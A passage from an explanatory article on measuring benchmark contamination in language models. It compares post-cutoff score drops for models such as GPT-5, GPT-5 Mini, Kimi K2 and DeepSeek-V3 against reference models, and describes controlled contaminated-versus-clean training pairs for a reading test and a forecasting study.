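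Newer models with cutoffs in 2024 showed no clear sign of a leak. Their scores fell by 0.5 points more than the reference models' for GPT-5 Mini and by 0.2 points less for Kimi K2, though effects of up to about 7 points remain possible for both. DeepSeek-V3's extra fall was 5.1 points, but it was larger when measured at dates two or three months before the model's cutoff. GPT-5 fell by 11.9 points less than the reference models, a significant difference. (The paper's explanation reverses the sign.) A leak to GPT-5 can't cause this. Either GPT-5 did better on the later problems, or the reference models had gained more from leaks of the earlier ones, and in both cases the comparison fails.

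#### Training the second model on purpose

Researchers can meet the assumptions more closely by training both models themselves. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes five pairs of training runs that differ only in whether the data includes 200 questions from a reading test. Both runs exclude another 200 questions. The effect of the leak is the gap between the two sets of questions in the contaminated run, minus the same gap in the clean run.

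Zhang and Stadie trained a similar pair for forecasting. Both models read news-style documents about the same questions, but only one model's documents gave the outcomes. At the artificial cutoff, the contaminated model's score fell by 0.052 on the study's scale and the clean model's by 0.012, an extra fall of 0.040. About 0.025 of that came from recalling outcomes. The other 0.015 seems to have arisen because most of the leaked outcomes were "no", which made the model lean toward "no" and do worse on later questions. Neither part is statistically significant on its own, but they show how the extra fall can overstate how much contamination raised the score before the cutoff. A programming model that had learned to reproduce old solutions could likewise do worse on new problems that only resemble the old ones.
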